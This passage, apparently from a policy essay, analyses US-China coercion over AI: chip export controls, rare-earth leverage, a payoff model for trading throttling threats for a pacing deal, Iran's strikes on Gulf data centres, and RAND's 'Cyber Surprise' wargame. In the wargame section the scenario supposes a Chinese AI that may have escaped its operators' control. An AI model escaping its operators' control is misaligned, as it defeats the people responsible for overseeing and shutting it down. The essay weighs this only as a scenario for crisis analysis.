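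The chip controls work mainly as denial. They slow Chinese AI whatever Beijing promises, and they make few demands that it could comply with. They do seem to hurt China. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* reports that China can't make enough good chips of its own, and calls this shortage the most significant threat to its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. But Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba have kept training models on American chips in third countries. And according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the controls "turbocharged" China's drive to supply itself, so the United States gains less each year from threatening to cut China off.

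The US government has also changed the purpose of its chip export controls. The Trump administration licensed Nvidia to sell its weaker H20 chip to China, hoping to keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology. Trump said in November that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That would keep China slightly behind rather than stop its progress. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that the administration is auctioning access to the highest bidder.

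This is a poor way to use leverage to get an AI system disabled. If China can obtain chips by offering something else, such as money or a trade concession, it does not need to offer restraint in AI. Tightening the controls for several reasons at once also weakens the assurance, as Pauly warned.

China's export controls have been easier to understand as coercion. China controls roughly 70 per cent of the world's rare-earth supply, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, and restricted exports in 2025 during its trade war with the United States. The two countries reached a truce that October and have since extended it to 10 January 2027. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* says China has become a much more confident negotiator, having reduced its dependence on the American market and shown that it will withhold minerals and magnets. Both economies were suffering, so the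 minerals were not the only reason for the truce.

Washington still tightened the chip controls, even though it risked losing those minerals again. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, to keep Chinese firms from using them through data centres in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described officials in Beijing who blamed divisions inside the American administration and hoped that Trump would restrain the hawks. He had not done so by the end of the month, when his administration warned American companies that recent moves by Beijing made it riskier to comply with American law in China (PBS News' *Trump administration issues new warning to U.S. companies about risks in China* (2026)).

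Each side has therefore shown that it can hurt the other, and the two have reached a trade truce. This is some evidence that rivals can exchange concessions under pressure. But the concessions were on tariffs and export permits, which a government can quickly reverse, and neither government gave up anything it thought its survival might depend on.

### Trading pressure for a slower pace

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose using this kind of pressure to get a deal on AI itself. They wrote the piece for Lawfare in October, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower frontier development. They argue that China will not accept a deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Chips are the obvious thing to throttle, though the United States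 could restrict other trade too.

China negotiates over AI from behind the United States, which affects what agreements it would accept. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says that Beijing's AI priorities come mainly from fear of falling further behind, and much less from fear of what terrorists might do with a dangerous model. It puts the gap at eight months and says that China thinks it can close it. If so, Beijing would see an agreement that slowed both countries equally as one that kept China behind.

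A threat of throttling is supposed to leave China choosing between second place and a race with fewer chips, instead of a race in which it has a fair chance of catching up. The earlier inequality shows when this works. Suppose, for illustration, that without throttling, racing on is worth 20 more to China than a pacing deal, and that throttling would leave it 40 worse off. Let p be the chance that the United States throttles China if it refuses the deal, and q the chance that it does so even if China signs. Leaving out the danger of losing control, China signs if (p − q) × 40 is more than 20.

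| Situation | China signs if q is |
|---|---|
| The United States is certain to throttle after a refusal (p = 1) | Below 0.5 |
| Fear of losing rare earths makes it hesitate (p = 0.4) | It never signs |
| It hesitates, but better terms cut the value of racing on from 20 to 10 | Below 0.15 |
| It is certain to throttle and also offers the better terms | Below 0.75 |

So the threat could still work on a country that is behind, despite the objection, but recent events make the conditions it needs doubtful. China can retaliate by restricting minerals, which lowers p, the chance that the United States would carry out the threat if China refused. And q, the chance that China would face controls even if it complied, looks high. The United States tightened its chip controls the same week as a friendly summit, and Bessent said the day after the summit that it would restrict sales of advanced chips.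 Goldstein and Salib's threat would be more useful if the United States wrote down which controls it would lift in exchange for which limits, and didn't change those controls during the talks.

To offer the better terms in the table, the United States would also have to give China either a share of the benefits or a chance to catch up. The officials Qian interviewed wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, so they would presumably dislike both.

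The leverage also may not last. China Focus reports that when American tariffs made Chinese goods more expensive, supply chains rerouted around the tariffs. Chips are harder to reroute than furniture, but the data centres in third countries show that it happens. The threat is probably strongest now and will weaken as China's own chips improve, which is an argument for using it soon if it is used at all.

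The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that pacing talks require mutual self-interest, not mutual trust, and that important groups may not take part until at least one of the two governments treats pacing as a possibility. The first claim seems right about the start of a negotiation, but it understates the need for trust later, because even a deal that suits both sides requires each to believe that the other won't cheat.

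### The strikes in the Gulf

During the 2026 war, Iran struck data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services. TechRadar says the attack knocked some American warfighting capabilities offline, and takes this as a sign that bombing is fairly effective against AI systems. It makes the claim in a single sentence without details, so this is weak evidence.

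The strikes do show that a much weaker state can hit an American company's data centres, at least when they are in a country within range of its missiles. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that where to build is therefore becoming a strategic decision as well as a commercial one. It recommends that governments decide which equipment and which kinds of work can go to which countries before the investments become too costly to reverse. A government that followed this advice might keep its largest training runs at home and use foreign sites to serve ordinary customers.

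Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf are poor evidence about coercion over AI. The hardest question for a state considering a strike on a rival's data centre is whether it would start a war, and Iran did not face this question because the war had already begun. Iran was attacking its enemy's infrastructure, as it might have attacked a port or an airfield, rather than trying to make a government abandon an AI system because of what the system might become. The Gulf states that host the data centres also have no nuclear weapons, so the strikes don't show whether a state would dare to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country such as the United States or China.

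Nor does an outage show that the attacker has disabled a model, since copies of the weights may survive elsewhere.

The attack complicates Patell and Guest's proposal that a state deposit AI chips abroad, because a third country might destroy the chips during an unrelated war. The state would then have lost its deposit without breaking its promise, and would have less reason to keep that promise.

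### What players do in a simulated crisis

No government is known to have faced a crisis over a rival's advanced AI, so researchers have run simulated ones. The RAND Corporation has run a series of "Day After AGI" exercises, including "Cyber Surprise," which is about an AI-driven confrontation with China. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes RAND's report on that exercise. RAND held six sessions in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national-security officials. The participants played members of the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president in an emergency.

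The scenario began with an intelligence report that China had built an AI system called LING MAO, which could analyse software, write it and repair its weaknesses. The United States had long had secret access to Chinese networks, but it began to lose that access as LING MAO fixed the flaws that made it possible. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telecommunications, and others disrupted Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence pointed towards Beijing but was inconclusive. The Chinese government might have ordered the attacks, the AI might have escaped its operators' control, or someone else might have been exploiting the confusion.

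Many players wanted to act aggressively, either by sabotaging the Chinese system or by using whatever access the United States still had before it disappeared. Some suggested an intelligence operation to get hold of the model. Several feared a lasting shift in the balance of power that could justify risking retaliation.

This is close to what MAIM predicts, but not very reassuring about MAIM. The players did not know how capable LING MAO was, or even how advanced comparable American models were. They moved towards sabotage mostly because they feared they would soon be unable to do it. A state that hardened its networks in such a situation, even for purely defensive reasons, might provoke the attack it was trying to prevent.

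The three possible explanations also called for different responses. If Beijing had ordered the attacks, sabotage might at least have hit the right target. If the AI was out of control, China's engineers would have known more about it than anyone in Washington, and an American attack on their networks could have made it harder to shut down. If a third party was responsible, sabotage would have given China a reason to become defensive or retaliate, while the real attacker carried on. Calling Beijing would not have settled the question, because the Chinese government would have denied responsibility in all three cases. But asking for specific evidence, such as logs or the shutdown of one named system, might have helped show whether China had ordered the attacks or lost control of the AI.

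RAND ran these sessions before the September incident channel existed. The same scenario would be worth running again with the channel available and a second team playing the Chinese leadership, to see whether the American players use the channel and whether the Chinese team believes them.

The players also complained that they had no plan to follow. They wanted guidance, written before a crisis, on protecting infrastructure, managing economic disruption and working with allies. The lack of a plan is probably the exercise's most dependable finding, because the players could see it directly and it doesn't depend on whether real officials would make the same choices.

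The exercise is weak evidence of what a government would do. The players knew that nobody would die if they guessed wrong, and that they wouldn't have to explain a war to voters. A real president would also have heard from people with an interest in caution, such as banks or allied governments. And the designers had written a scenario in which American access was disappearing, which made "use it or lose it" a natural argument. If China's AI had damaged mostly Chinese companies, the players might have offered help.

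Six sessions are also very few. Even if all six groups had ended by choosing sabotage, that result would occur about one time in twenty if the true rate were only 61 per cent. That calculation treats the groups as a random sample of possible governments, but they drew on a small circle of American security experts who had probably read many of the same papers. The exercises Abecassis described, in which sabotage slowed both countries without stopping either, are further limited because someone had to decide in advance how well sabotage works.

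In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) discusses AI companies that rehearse for the aftermath of a catastrophic cyberattack, and criticizes news media for treating the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. He thinks American cybersecurity debates have followed the same pattern for thirty years. The warning also applies to RAND's exercise, because readers who remember how eagerly the players turned to sabotage can easily forget that RAND invented LING MAO.
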